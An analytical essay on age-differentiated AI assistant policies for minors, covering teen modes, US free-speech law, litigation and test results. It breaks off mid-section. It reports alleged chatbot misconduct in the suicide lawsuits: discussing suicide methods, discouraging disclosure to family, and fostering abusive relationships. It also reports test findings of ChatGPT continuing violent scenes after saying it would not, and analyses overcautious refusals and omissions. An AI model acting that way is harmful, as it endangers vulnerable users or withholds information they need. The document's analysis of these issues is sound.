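# Should AI assistants behave differently for minors? The question judged against law on children's information rights

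## How AI assistants treat users under 18, and the legal terms needed to judge it

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. Two-thirds of 9- to 17-year-olds have tried an AI chatbot, according to survey figures in the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a testing group inside the US nonprofit Common Sense Media.

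Companies that make AI assistants now treat minors, meaning people under 18, differently from adults. Some keep minors out. Others run a teen mode, a restricted version for users they know or believe to be 13 to 17. An age-differentiated policy is any rule that makes an assistant respond differently to users believed to be minors. Legislatures have started to demand such policies too, but child-safety groups, parents, librarians and children's-rights lawyers disagree about whether they are right. Courts and librarians spent decades arguing over many of the same questions about books, films and internet filters.

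### Seven ways to answer a 15-year-old differently

Suppose a 15-year-old asks an assistant how emergency contraception works. An adult who asked the same question would get roughly this answer. The usual pill, levonorgestrel, works mainly by delaying ovulation and does not end a pregnancy that has already begun. It works better the sooner someone takes it and is labeled for use within 72 hours after sex. A second drug, ulipristal, works up to five days after sex. US pharmacies sell levonorgestrel without a prescription to buyers of any age, so a 15-year-old in the US could act on the answer the same day.

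A company that wants her reply to differ from the adult's has at least seven ways to do it, and it can combine several of them:

- Exclude the user. The company sets a minimum age of 18 and closes any account it finds to be a minor's, so she gets no reply because she has no account.
- Refuse. The assistant tells her that it can't discuss the subject.
- Omit detail. It explains that pills exist which can prevent pregnancy after sex, but leaves out their names or the time limit.
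- Change tone. She gets the same facts in plainer words, with more care about how she may be feeling.
- Add a referral. The full answer comes with a suggestion to talk to a pharmacist, a clinic or an adult she trusts.
- Decline role play. The assistant gives her the facts but won't act out a scene between a couple in which the question comes up.
- Alert a parent. The assistant may answer in full, while the company separately notifies her mother or father.

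These measures disadvantage her to very different degrees. A gentler tone or a referral removes nothing from the answer. A refusal leaves her without one, but she knows she has to look elsewhere. An omission can be worse than a refusal, because a reply without the 72-hour limit looks complete and gives her no reason to look further. An alert doesn't change the answer, but she may not ask if she expects a parent to hear of it. "Stricter for minors" is therefore too broad a description to argue about, since someone could reasonably favour referrals and oppose omissions, or accept a ban on romantic role play while wanting every factual question answered.

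### OpenAI's rules for minors

OpenAI publishes its rules for minors in some detail, and children name ChatGPT far more often than any other consumer chatbot. The rules belong to the Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the company announced a set of Under-18 Principles for users aged 13 to 17, after showing them to outside experts including the American Psychological Association. They rest on four commitments:

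- to put teen safety first, "even when it may conflict with other goals";
- to promote real-world support, by encouraging offline relationships and trusted resources;
- to treat teens like teens, neither talking down to them nor treating them as adults;
- to be transparent, by setting clear expectations.

OpenAI also listed the higher-risk areas in which its models should take extra care: suicide and self-harm, romantic or sexual role play, explicit or graphic material, dangerous substances and activities, disordered eating and body image concerns, and requests from teenagers to keep unsafe behaviour secret. When a conversation enters one of these areas, the teenager should encounter stronger guardrails, safer alternatives and encouragement to find trusted help offline. If the danger is imminent, the model should urge the teenager to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

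On a natural reading, a question about emergency contraception falls outside that list, because it is a health question and nothing in it is graphic. But a cautious model might class any talk of sex as explicit, and if the girl adds that her parents must not find out, her message starts to resemble a request to keep a secret about unsafe behaviour. The four commitments also don't mention access to information. A model that follows them in order therefore has a stated reason to hold back and only an implied one (treating teens like teens) to answer fully.

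OpenAI's rules for teenagers differ most sharply from its rules for adults on role play. CDO Magazine reported in December 2025 that, under the new rules, models should avoid immersive romantic role play, first-person intimacy, and even non-graphic first-person sexual or violent role play with teenagers.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI combined these measures into a product. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version that switches on automatically when users give an age between 13 and 17, or when OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18. The company had already committed in December to treating users as under 18 by default when it isn't confident of their age. Adults who are placed in the teen version by mistake can leave it by verifying their age (MacRumors, *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts*, 2026).

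The Youth AI Safety Institute describes ChatGPT for Teens, which is not a separate app or model, as a bundle of settings, prompts, interface features and classifiers, which are programs that sort messages into categories such as "self-harm". A setting to reduce sensitive content is on by default, and teenagers cannot turn it off. Other features have little to do with withholding content, such as a study mode that guides pupils through problems step by step, reminders to take a break, and cues that ChatGPT is a machine. Parents who link their accounts get some controls and alerts. In August, OpenAI also tightened the rules on companionship, so the model should not use romantic language with minors, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. At the end of October, OpenAI added limits on weapons information for teenagers. These apply even to questions that appear harmless,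 according to *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (Chen, 2026).

The headline of Ortutay's *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* (2026) suggests broader restrictions than OpenAI's own wording. OpenAI describes safeguards around self-harm and "explicit sexual or graphic content", while preserving the ability to learn and explore. A ban on explicit content should still allow questions about contraception, which a ban on sex as a subject would block.

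How the product behaves can differ from how OpenAI describes it. The institute tested teen accounts in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts after the launch, more than 4,000 in all, which is a good way to find out what the new mode changed. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role play. But it missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought warranted across the mental health conditions they covered, and it kept talking like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person. The institute rated it an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The failures in its summary are nearly all underblocking, meaning protection that did not work. We learn little from them about overblocking, where teen mode withholds something it was never meant to withhold, though a product can fail in both ways at once.

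The companionship rules that the institute tested predate the newest Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes and judged the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one. His verdict is some reason to think the approach to minors carried over, though it concerns the document as a whole.

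In a new passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency and risks paternalism. He summarizes the position as saying that the model should warn people who are making a mistake and then let them make it. This is in tension with OpenAI's commitment to put teen safety first. Since OpenAI stated in December that its general principles apply to adults and teenagers alike, a model answering the 15-year-old girl presumably has to give weight to both.

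OpenAI has also tried to extend its approach beyond ChatGPT. With *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), it released written teen-safety policies that outside developers can give to a freely downloadable safety model, which then acts as a classifier for their own products. If many developers adopt these policies, OpenAI's view of what is suitable for teenagers will shape many other companies' services.

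### Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character.AI

Anthropic's terms require people who use Claude directly to be at least 18. But Anthropic lets other organisations build products for minors on top of Claude if they add safeguards, so the 15-year-old may meet the same model inside a tutoring app. To guide the model's behaviour, the company relies on a general document, *Claude's Constitution*, which it calls the final authority on its vision for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts that document's emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action. The contrast fits how the two companies handle age, since OpenAI writes rules for minors while Anthropic mostly tries to exclude them.

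Google, like OpenAI, lets teenagers use its chatbot but gives them a modified version. It opened the chatbot, then called Bard, to teenagers in November 2023, with extra guardrails around subjects such as illegal or age-restricted substances and a feature that checked factual answers against web search. In 2025 it began to admit children under 13 through accounts their parents manage.

Meta restricts both the subjects its AI discusses with teenagers and the products they can use. In August 2025, after Reuters revealed internal guidelines that had permitted "sensual" conversations with children, Meta announced that it was training its AI to refuse any discussion of self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with teenagers and to refer them to expert resources instead. In October it adopted the PG-13 film rating as a guide for what its AI tells teenagers. In January 2026 it announced that it would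 suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities, until a new version was ready. Teenagers could still use the general assistant.

Character.AI, whose whole business is conversation with invented characters, went further and removed minors from open-ended chat in November 2025. It kept their accounts open and offered them other features, such as guided stories. Perhaps because minors can still use these features, its May 2026 terms of service still include a clause giving users under 18 a version of the model designed to reduce "sensitive or suggestive content", as recorded by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to company terms. The exclusion applies to a type of conversation, and a minor who wanted only facts about contraception would lose little by it.

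### State action, subject and viewpoint

These are all decisions by private companies, which matters a good deal in US law because the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, restrains government. Lawyers call conduct attributable to government "state action", which includes the acts of a legislature, a city library or a public school district. A private company's own choices usually are not state action, even when the company is large or runs something that feels like a public service. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a private nonprofit running New York's public-access television channels was not a state actor, even though the city had chosen it to run them.

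US courts have also long recognised a right to receive information, the listener's side of free speech, and minors have this right to some extent. But it applies only against the government. If ChatGPT refuses to tell the 15-year-old about levonorgestrel because of OpenAI's own policy, she has no First Amendment case against OpenAI.

Pressure from officials can blur the line between private rules and state action. CDO Magazine noted that 42 state attorneys general jointly urged technology companies to add protections for children about a week before OpenAI published its Under-18 Principles. The Supreme Court confirmed in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may try to persuade a company but may not threaten it with penalties to suppress speech they dislike. The timing of the attorneys general's letter does not turn OpenAI's rules into state action without evidence of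 coercion.

Once government is involved, courts look at how a rule picks out the speech it restricts. A rule that bars assistants from discussing contraception with minors restricts a subject, while one that lets them tell minors contraception is wrong, but not that it is acceptable, restricts a viewpoint. Courts are suspicious of both and almost never tolerate viewpoint discrimination. The distinction matters most where government has to choose among subjects anyway, as a school does when it sets a curriculum.

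The distinction is harder to apply to AI assistants than to books. A librarian only decides whether to shelve a book, while an assistant can discuss a subject and still favor one side, for instance by giving the pill's failure rate and side effects but omitting how well it works when taken promptly. Detecting viewpoint discrimination in an assistant would require comparing many answers, because no single refusal would reveal it.

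### Levels of scrutiny

When someone challenges a law that burdens speech, the court first decides how strong a justification the government must give. This standard is called the level of scrutiny, and US courts use three.

| Level | What the law needs in order to stand | Where courts typically use it | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | A legitimate aim and a reasonable link between the aim and the law | Laws that do not burden speech or another fundamental right | The law stands |
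| Intermediate | An important aim unrelated to suppressing speech, and no substantially greater burden on speech than the aim requires | Laws that burden speech without targeting its content, such as noise limits | Varies |
| Strict | A compelling aim, and the least restrictive means of achieving it | Laws that single out speech by subject or viewpoint | The law falls |

The choice of level of scrutiny often decides the case. In 2011 the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a California ban on selling violent video games to minors and struck it down. In 2025 it applied intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages and upheld it. The Texas law concerned sexual material of the kind that US law calls "harmful to minors", which is lawful for adults but which states may keep from children. US law has no such category for violence. AI assistants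 discuss many subjects, so a law about what they may tell minors could resemble either case, depending on which answers it covers.

### The same restriction in three legal settings

Take one rule, that an assistant must not describe emergency contraception in detail to anyone under 18, and change only who imposes it.

If OpenAI adopts the rule on its own, there is no First Amendment question. People can still object that the rule is bad policy, and consumer-protection law can apply to a company that misdescribes its product. The institute's complaint that ChatGPT for Teens may give parents "false confidence" is an objection of that sort.

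If a state legislature orders every AI company to adopt the rule, that is state action, and a court has to choose a level of scrutiny. The company can sue over its own speech, although the law is unsettled on how far a chatbot's output counts as the company's speech. Minors can invoke their right to receive information, and so can adults whom the system misclassifies as minors. Some mandates add a notice without removing any information. One in California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

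OpenAI wants some of its choices to become legal duties, at least in Europe. In *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026), the company asks regulators to require a protective default whenever a provider cannot tell with enough confidence whether a user is under 18. It also proposes a minimum baseline for minors that would rule out graphic or immersive sexual and violent content, instructions for dangerous stunts, appearance ratings and restrictive diet coaching. OpenAI may impose all of these restrictions on its own users without giving a reason, but an American legislature that put them into a statute would have to defend each one. I would not expect them to fare equally well, because decades of precedent support withholding graphic sexual content from minors, while very little supports withholding diet advice.

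If a public school district supplies the assistant, the government is again acting, but as an educator. Schools choose textbooks and set lessons without needing a compelling justification for each omission. A district could argue that an assistant it buys and configures is part of its teaching, or that the answers are government speech, meaning expression that counts as the government's own and that private people cannot challenge under the Free Speech Clause. A pupil could reply that the assistant is more like the school library, where some judges have been willing to ask why a book was removed. The district's restriction also binds only its own tool, and the girl can put the same question to another assistant on her phone. OpenAI intends ChatGPT for Teens for learning outside the classroom and offers schools a separate product that they manage themselves, so whether she is using a school's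 assistant can depend on which account she logs in to.

These categories come from US law. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child places duties on governments that can include regulating private companies, so outside the US, an argument based on children's rights can still be made without state action.

### Four positions

The law can tell us who may restrict an assistant's answers, and it leaves open whether anyone should. Four answers to that question recur.

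Supporters of stricter defaults believe assistants should be more cautious with all minors, because young people are easier to harm and because, as OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) puts it, responsibility "should not fall primarily on parents or young people themselves". Supporters of parental choice believe parents should set the limits instead of a company or a legislature, because families differ in their values and in their children. Librarians who defend equal access believe age alone is no reason to withhold information. Supporters of evolving capacities, a principle of the UN Convention, believe limits should loosen as children become able to exercise their rights alone, so that a 17-year-old would get fuller answers than a 13-year-old.

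## The case for stricter behaviour toward minors

People who want assistants to be more cautious with minors differ on how far to go. The American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body of US psychologists, published a health advisory on AI and adolescents in June 2025. It asked developers to give young users protective default settings, remind them that they are talking to a machine, cut back features built to persuade or hold attention, and limit exposure to harmful or inaccurate content. The APA also wanted teenagers to keep using AI for learning and warned that age is not a reliable marker of maturity.

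Common Sense Media became much stricter within a few months. It called separate experiences for minors "the right direction" in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*, written before the institute's testers had tried the new mode. By October it wanted OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent testers had confirmed that the protections work. Some bereaved parents are at least as severe. A press release from Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents families suing OpenAI, opens with a parent's complaint that because the company may talk to children, "I can no longer talk to mine." OpenAI also supports stricter behaviour toward minors, since it ranks teen safety above its other goals, but it keeps ChatGPT open to teenagers.

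Of these demands, only exclusion would certainly keep the 15-year-old from getting her answer about emergency contraception. The others might, depending on how a company carries them out. Their supporters make four arguments: teenagers' judgement is still developing, an assistant responds to its user while a book can't, a missing answer is easier to repair than a death, and a company that profits from young users owes them care.

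### Adolescent judgement

Impulse control keeps improving into the twenties, while sensitivity to reward, especially social reward, peaks in the middle teens. Gardner and Steinberg (2005) had people play a driving game either alone or with friends watching. Having friends watch made 13- to 16-year-olds take many more risks but made little difference to adults over 24. Supporters of stricter defaults infer that a warm, always available chatbot will also affect teenagers more than adults. That is plausible, but the study did not test chatbots, and a chatbot can't mock a teenager in front of classmates as a friend can.

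Icenogle and colleagues (2019) tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries and found that reasoning and memory reached adult levels at about 16, whereas self-restraint and resistance to peers were still developing after 18. The American Psychological Association had been accused of inconsistency for telling the US Supreme Court that teenagers were mature enough to decide about an abortion without their parents, and later that they were too immature to face the death penalty. Steinberg and colleagues (2009) used the same distinction to defend it, arguing that teenagers usually decide about abortion slowly and with advice, whereas they usually commit crimes impulsively.

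The developmental evidence supports limits on long emotional exchanges much more strongly than limits on factual answers, at least for older teenagers. A 16-year-old reading about how a pill works mostly uses abilities that are already close to an adult's, but the same teenager in distress at two in the morning, an hour into a conversation, relies on less mature ones. For younger teenagers, the evidence supports more caution about both. KPUG's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that earlier Common Sense research found 13- and 14-year-olds significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice.

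### How an assistant differs from a book

Robbie Torney, who directs AI programs at Common Sense, told the same outlet that chatbots affect young people differently from search engines because they are "fundamentally designed to feel human". Unlike a book, an assistant responds to what the user has just said, adjusts its tone and offers to continue, so it can go along with a bad idea step by step.

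An assistant can also help in ways a book can't, such as by detecting that a question about painkillers has become one about overdose, correcting a misunderstanding, or giving a frightened reader a phone number. The difference between books and assistants is therefore a reason to care how an assistant behaves, but only sometimes a reason to make it tell minors less.

In one of the newest lawsuits, Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer, is suing OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias in April 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the family alleges that after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor, drew him into increasingly dark ideas, and continued after he disclosed suicidal thoughts. If the allegations are true, most of what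 went wrong was the assistant's response to that disclosure. A ban on discussing Stoicism with 15-year-olds would not address this, and it would remove a legitimate subject, since any decent library has Marcus Aurelius and Seneca.

Headline figures on chatbot use don't clearly show how many teenagers have conversations of this kind. Pew Research Center surveyed US 13- to 17-year-olds in autumn 2025 and found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten used them every day. More than half had used chatbots to search for information or for help with schoolwork. Far fewer had used them for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%). In a survey of 12- to 21-year-olds by McBain and colleagues (2025), 13% had sought mental health advice from generative AI.

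Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports that three in four teenagers use AI for companionship. That figure appears to come from the organisation's own survey that year, in which 72% had tried an AI companion at least once. Trying one out of curiosity is very different from depending on it, and Pew's 12% is the better guide to how many teenagers bring their troubles to a chatbot. That is still about two and a half million Americans.

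### The argument from irreversible harm

On the stricter view, an assistant should accept many mistaken refusals to prevent one death, because death is irreversible and a teenager who is wrongly refused an answer can still ask a teacher or open another website.

The argument has a simple structure. Let p be the share of askers whom an answer would help to do themselves serious harm, H the size of that harm, and c the cost to everyone else of going without the answer. Some people will find the same information elsewhere, so let a be the share of the endangered askers whom a refusal really stops, and b the share of the others whom it stops. Withholding the answer does more good than harm when

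p × a × H > (1 − p) × b × c

Because the possible harm is enormous, even a tiny chance of it can justify a refusal. Supporters who say the answer "can be found elsewhere" are claiming that a refusal takes little away from the minor, but if the facts are a search away, it probably prevents little harm too. If a refusal reduces the benefit and the harm by the same proportion, the availability of other sources no longer counts in favour of restriction.

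Supporters reply, with good reason, that a crisis can pass. Several countries have made a common means of suicide harder to get, and their total suicides often fell even though other means remained. Delay alone evidently protects some people, so a can stay well above b for a teenager acting on impulse. This argument supports refusing instructions on self-harm, but it doesn't apply to subjects where nobody is in an acute crisis. For those, a company would need other evidence that refusing prevents harm.

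Silence can also do permanent harm. Emergency contraception works only within a few days of sex, and a girl who spends two of those days looking for a better source may end up with a pregnancy she could have prevented. A teenager who gets a refusal instead of a crisis line may not ask anyone else. The inequality still applies in these cases, but c is no longer small.

### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

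Supporters of restriction point above all to two deaths. One was that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that autumn, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his death. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of the case, holding that Character.AI could count as a product subject to product liability law. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) lists that ruling first among its takeaways from the case.

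At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy. Judge Conway therefore made no finding about why Setzer died. The parties settled in January 2026, before a jury heard the evidence. In October, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI had gone bankrupt.

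Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August. They allege that ChatGPT started as a homework helper and became his confidant, discussed methods of suicide with him, and discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It argued in its answer to the court that the assistant had pointed him toward help more than a hundred times, that he had been suicidal before he used it, and that he had bypassed its safeguards in breach of OpenAI's terms.

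The Raine case is still pending before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, where the court grouped it with eleven other suits in June 2026. By 1 December the group had grown to 33. The families rely partly on strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal, explains the Raines' argument that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI replies that product liability does not apply because ChatGPT is a service. The court has not yet ruled on OpenAI's argument, which eDiscovery Today (2026) discussed alongside the Character.AI ruling.

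Both cases have established that such claims are serious enough to litigate, but not that a chatbot caused a death. An age-based remedy also fits the wider group of cases poorly. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, gives the ages of the dead in the first five wrongful-death suits as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Three of the five were adults, whom a teen mode would not have covered. If an assistant responds badly to suicidal people, the first remedy is to improve its responses to everyone, and a rule for minors has to add something beyond that.

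### What studies can show about cause

Studies have not answered the questions that the lawsuits leave open. Surveys such as Pew's record who uses chatbots and for what. They can't show whether chatbots make teenagers lonely or lonely teenagers turn to chatbots, and both could be happening.

In audits, researchers pose as teenagers and score the assistant's replies. An audit can show that an assistant gave a dangerous answer or failed to mention a crisis line, but it can't show how the reply would have affected a teenager, because no real teenager reads it.

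In a four-week experiment, Fang and colleagues (2025), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT, such as by voice or text and on personal or impersonal topics. People who used it more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. However, participants chose how much they used it, so heavy use may have led to loneliness and dependence, or the reverse. The experiment also included only adults and had no group that went without a chatbot.

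Suicide is even harder to study. It is rare enough that a trial would need an enormous number of participants, and no ethics board would let researchers randomly assign teenagers to a chatbot they suspected was dangerous. In a 2023 national survey, one in five US high-school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. Since most teenagers use chatbots, many suicidal teenagers would be talking to one even if chatbots had no effect on suicide. A large number of these conversations is therefore weak evidence that chatbots make teenagers suicidal, but much better evidence that companies need to decide how their assistants will respond.

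The claim that assistants harm minors therefore remains unproven, but it is far from refuted. Long transcripts can show how encouragement built up in an individual case, and a careful parent may reasonably act on that. A legislature or company should want more evidence before restricting whole subjects for millions of people, and the companies hold the data that could provide it. OpenAI, for example, introduced its teen mode gradually and could have measured the effects by choosing at random which teenagers got it first.

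### What a company owes young users

A company that invites children in and gains from their presence should take reasonable care of them, as a swimming pool or a summer camp does. This argument from responsibility doesn't depend on proof of past deaths, and state governments are now making a version of it in court. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. It describes the suits as separate but coordinated, with long identical passages and many claims that echo earlier ones against Meta. These are also accusations, and OpenAI has yet to answer them at trial.

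OpenAI gains from teenagers even when they pay nothing. The Youth AI Safety Institute saw no advertisements on free accounts registered to 13-year-olds, but it often saw product recommendations with prices and links. OpenAI also uses teenagers' conversations to train its models unless someone opts out.

A duty of care toward minors does not obviously require telling them less. A pharmacist owes a 15-year-old customer care, and we would think badly of one who met that duty by refusing to explain how a medicine works. Liability tends to push companies toward refusing. A family can sue over an answer that preceded a death, but hardly anyone sues over an answer that was never given, so a legal department that thinks only about lawsuits will prefer too many refusals to too few. The duty of care is a sound reason to demand competence from OpenAI, but it would take a further argument to show that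 the company should withhold answers from minors.

### The October 2026 test of ChatGPT for Teens

The fullest evidence about a working teen mode comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* assessment. Before any scoring, three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 mental health prompts and marked the 201 that required a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical service. Testers ran the prompts on parent-linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds and set a 95% pass mark for the most serious dangers.

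| Replies to the prompts that called for a crisis resource | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Named a hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Named a hotline, suicide and self-harm prompts only | 88% | 77% |
| Named a hotline, depression prompts only | 63% | 3% |
| Named a hotline, substance-use prompts only | 4% | 58% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

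The finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four referrals comes from the first row, where the decline is only about six prompts out of 201. The fall in hotline referrals is larger and harder to dismiss, especially for depression. ChatGPT also stopped asking about the user's immediate safety in most replies, and the reading level of its replies rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade. But it gave crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit disorder, none of which needed them.

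To check the parental alerts, testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent and posed as four teenagers in crisis for between five minutes and an hour. No parent received an alert. Across weeks of testing on other accounts, four alerts arrived. The study features also failed. With Study mode off, ChatGPT usually showed a homework reminder but still completed all 80 assignments, up from about 80% of assignments before the launch.

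Teen mode's content restrictions mostly worked. ChatGPT refused sexual role play and generally gave no self-harm methods or starvation diets, though it continued some violent scenes right after saying it wouldn't. Clinicians judged much of the advice in its crisis replies to be sound. The institute is right to treat the missing hotlines as a safety failure, but they are also an information failure, since even a librarian who opposes all age limits would want a teenager in crisis to have the number.

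OpenAI disputes the findings, according to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026). The company told Fried that much of the alert testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, that pupils can leave Study Hours by design, and that its own larger data show more hotline referrals to minors over the same period. It also said that its system can take up to two weeks to estimate a user's age. Testers had posed as young teenagers for seven days on accounts registered to 19-year-olds and were not moved to the teen version.

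Some of this is persuasive. Seven days is shorter than two weeks, and the institute acknowledges that some of its accounts had been linked for less than the roughly three hours that OpenAI says alerts require. But others had been linked for longer and still produced no alert, and OpenAI added the three-hour condition to its help pages only after reviewing a draft of the findings. The company hasn't published the hotline data, so outsiders can't check its claim. The institute's evidence also has limits. It tested in July and again in September, so a change in the underlying model could account for some of the differences, and it didn't measure how closely its scorers agreed. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) noted that Common Sense receives money from OpenAI, which makes hostility toward the company an unlikely explanation for the harsh verdict.

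### More restriction, or less faith in teen modes

The institute concluded that OpenAI should shut teenagers out until independent tests succeed, and should treat all users as minors until it has verified that they are adults. Its reasoning starts with what parents will believe. Torney told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that parents who trust the announcement will expect a chatbot that warns them of trouble, doesn't act like a friend and doesn't do the homework. If it does none of this reliably, the safeguard can be worse than none, because parents may watch less closely.

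A sceptic can draw a different conclusion from the same results. OpenAI has more money and data than almost any other company that could attempt a teen mode, yet after the mode launched, replies to children in crisis contained fewer hotline numbers. Testers also found no difference between how it treated a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. If this is what careful age-based design achieves, more of it may bring more refusals and labels without making anyone safer.

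Excluding teenagers could leave some of them less protected, because those who lose their accounts can open new ones with a false birth date and would then have neither the teen mode nor a linked parent. In the institute's experiment with the 19-year-olds' accounts, ChatGPT acknowledged in its replies that the user was 13 but left the adult settings in place. To prevent teenagers from getting around exclusion this way, OpenAI would have to verify the age of every adult as well. On balance, the test gives a strong reason to repair crisis responses and to stop advertising alerts that parents can't rely on. It gives much weaker support to shutting teenagers out, because the institute never measured what they would lose or where they would go.

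### ITIF's objections

Alex Ambrose had attacked the wider programme two months earlier, on behalf of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies. Her main complaint in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) is that legislators are reusing ideas that failed on social media, such as age checks, content limits and outright bans, which cut children off from benefits and burden adults. She wants solutions to start with parents, because families and children differ.

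Common Sense drew nearly the opposite lesson from social media. It says parental controls don't help most families, because parents don't understand them or never switch them on. Both claims could be true, in which case neither bans nor controls will do much. Parental controls are also weakest for some of the teenagers at greatest risk. One character in the alert test was a suicidal 14-year-old living with an abusive father, and a message to her parent might have made things worse.

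Ambrose also objects to vague definitions of harm. The objection is easy to answer for crises, because the psychiatrists decided in advance which prompts required a referral. It is fairer when applied to the rules on companionship. The institute's examples of ChatGPT behaving too much like a friend include naming deep blue as its favourite colour and using phrases such as "I understand". Removing all such behaviour would make the assistant colder, and nobody has shown that a colder assistant is safer for an unhappy teenager.

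Ambrose also tells policymakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy", the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree, and not to spread a story about addiction. Lawyers for the bereaved families would answer that OpenAI chose emotional closeness over safety and that this choice is the defect. The San Francisco cases may eventually test that claim against internal documents, which would be better evidence than either side has now.

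Ambrose and the supporters of stricter defaults disagree less than it seems. She accepts that child suicides show a clear need for effective regulation of chatbots, and she lists conversations about suicidal thoughts among the things lawmakers should address. They disagree about what should happen when nobody has made a choice. OpenAI's rule is to assume the user is a minor when in doubt. Ambrose would have parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up, and would require apps with age-restricted content to check for that mark. A child whose parents never marked the device would get the adult version.

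## The case for letting parents decide

Ambrose's proposal to mark a child's device leaves the first decision to a parent. Supporters of parental choice would extend that principle to everything an assistant does with a minor. A company would still need a default, but parents could make the assistant stricter or looser. Neither the company nor the state could overrule them without a strong reason.

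Suppose two families each have a 15-year-old daughter who asks an AI assistant about emergency contraception. One couple wants her to bring such questions to them, perhaps for religious reasons. The other couple would be furious if the assistant left out the 72-hour limit. Any single rule for minors will be wrong for one of these families, and it is hard to see why OpenAI's staff or a state legislature should decide which. American parents are divided about AI in general. The National Parents Union's *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026), which draws on two national polls of 3,055 parents, reports that 46% think AI helps and 41% think it hurts.

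### Pierce v. Society of Sisters

The legal argument starts with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925). Oregon's voters had adopted a law in 1922 requiring parents to send most children between 8 and 16 to a public school. Parents needed a county official's written permission to teach a child at home. A private military academy and a Catholic order that ran schools sued and won. Justice James McReynolds wrote that the child is "not the mere creature of the State" and that the law unreasonably interfered with the liberty of parents and guardians to direct children's upbringing and education.

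Nobody in *Pierce* disputed that Oregon could inspect schools, make every child attend one, require subjects essential to citizenship and forbid teaching that was plainly harmful to the public. The ruling lets a state regulate the options parents choose from but not take the choice away. Under that precedent, a state could probably require every assistant to refer suicidal teenagers to a crisis line, but it would probably have trouble defending a law that let minors use only the state's own assistant.

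The Catholic order had also claimed that a child has a right to influence the parents' choice of school. The Court decided the case on the parents' liberty and the schools' business interests, and it did not address the child's claim.

### Scalia and Thomas on parental consent

*Pierce* protects parents against the state, but it doesn't settle whether a state may act on their behalf by forbidding other people to speak to a child unless a parent agrees. Justices Clarence Thomas and Antonin Scalia disagreed about that in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors.

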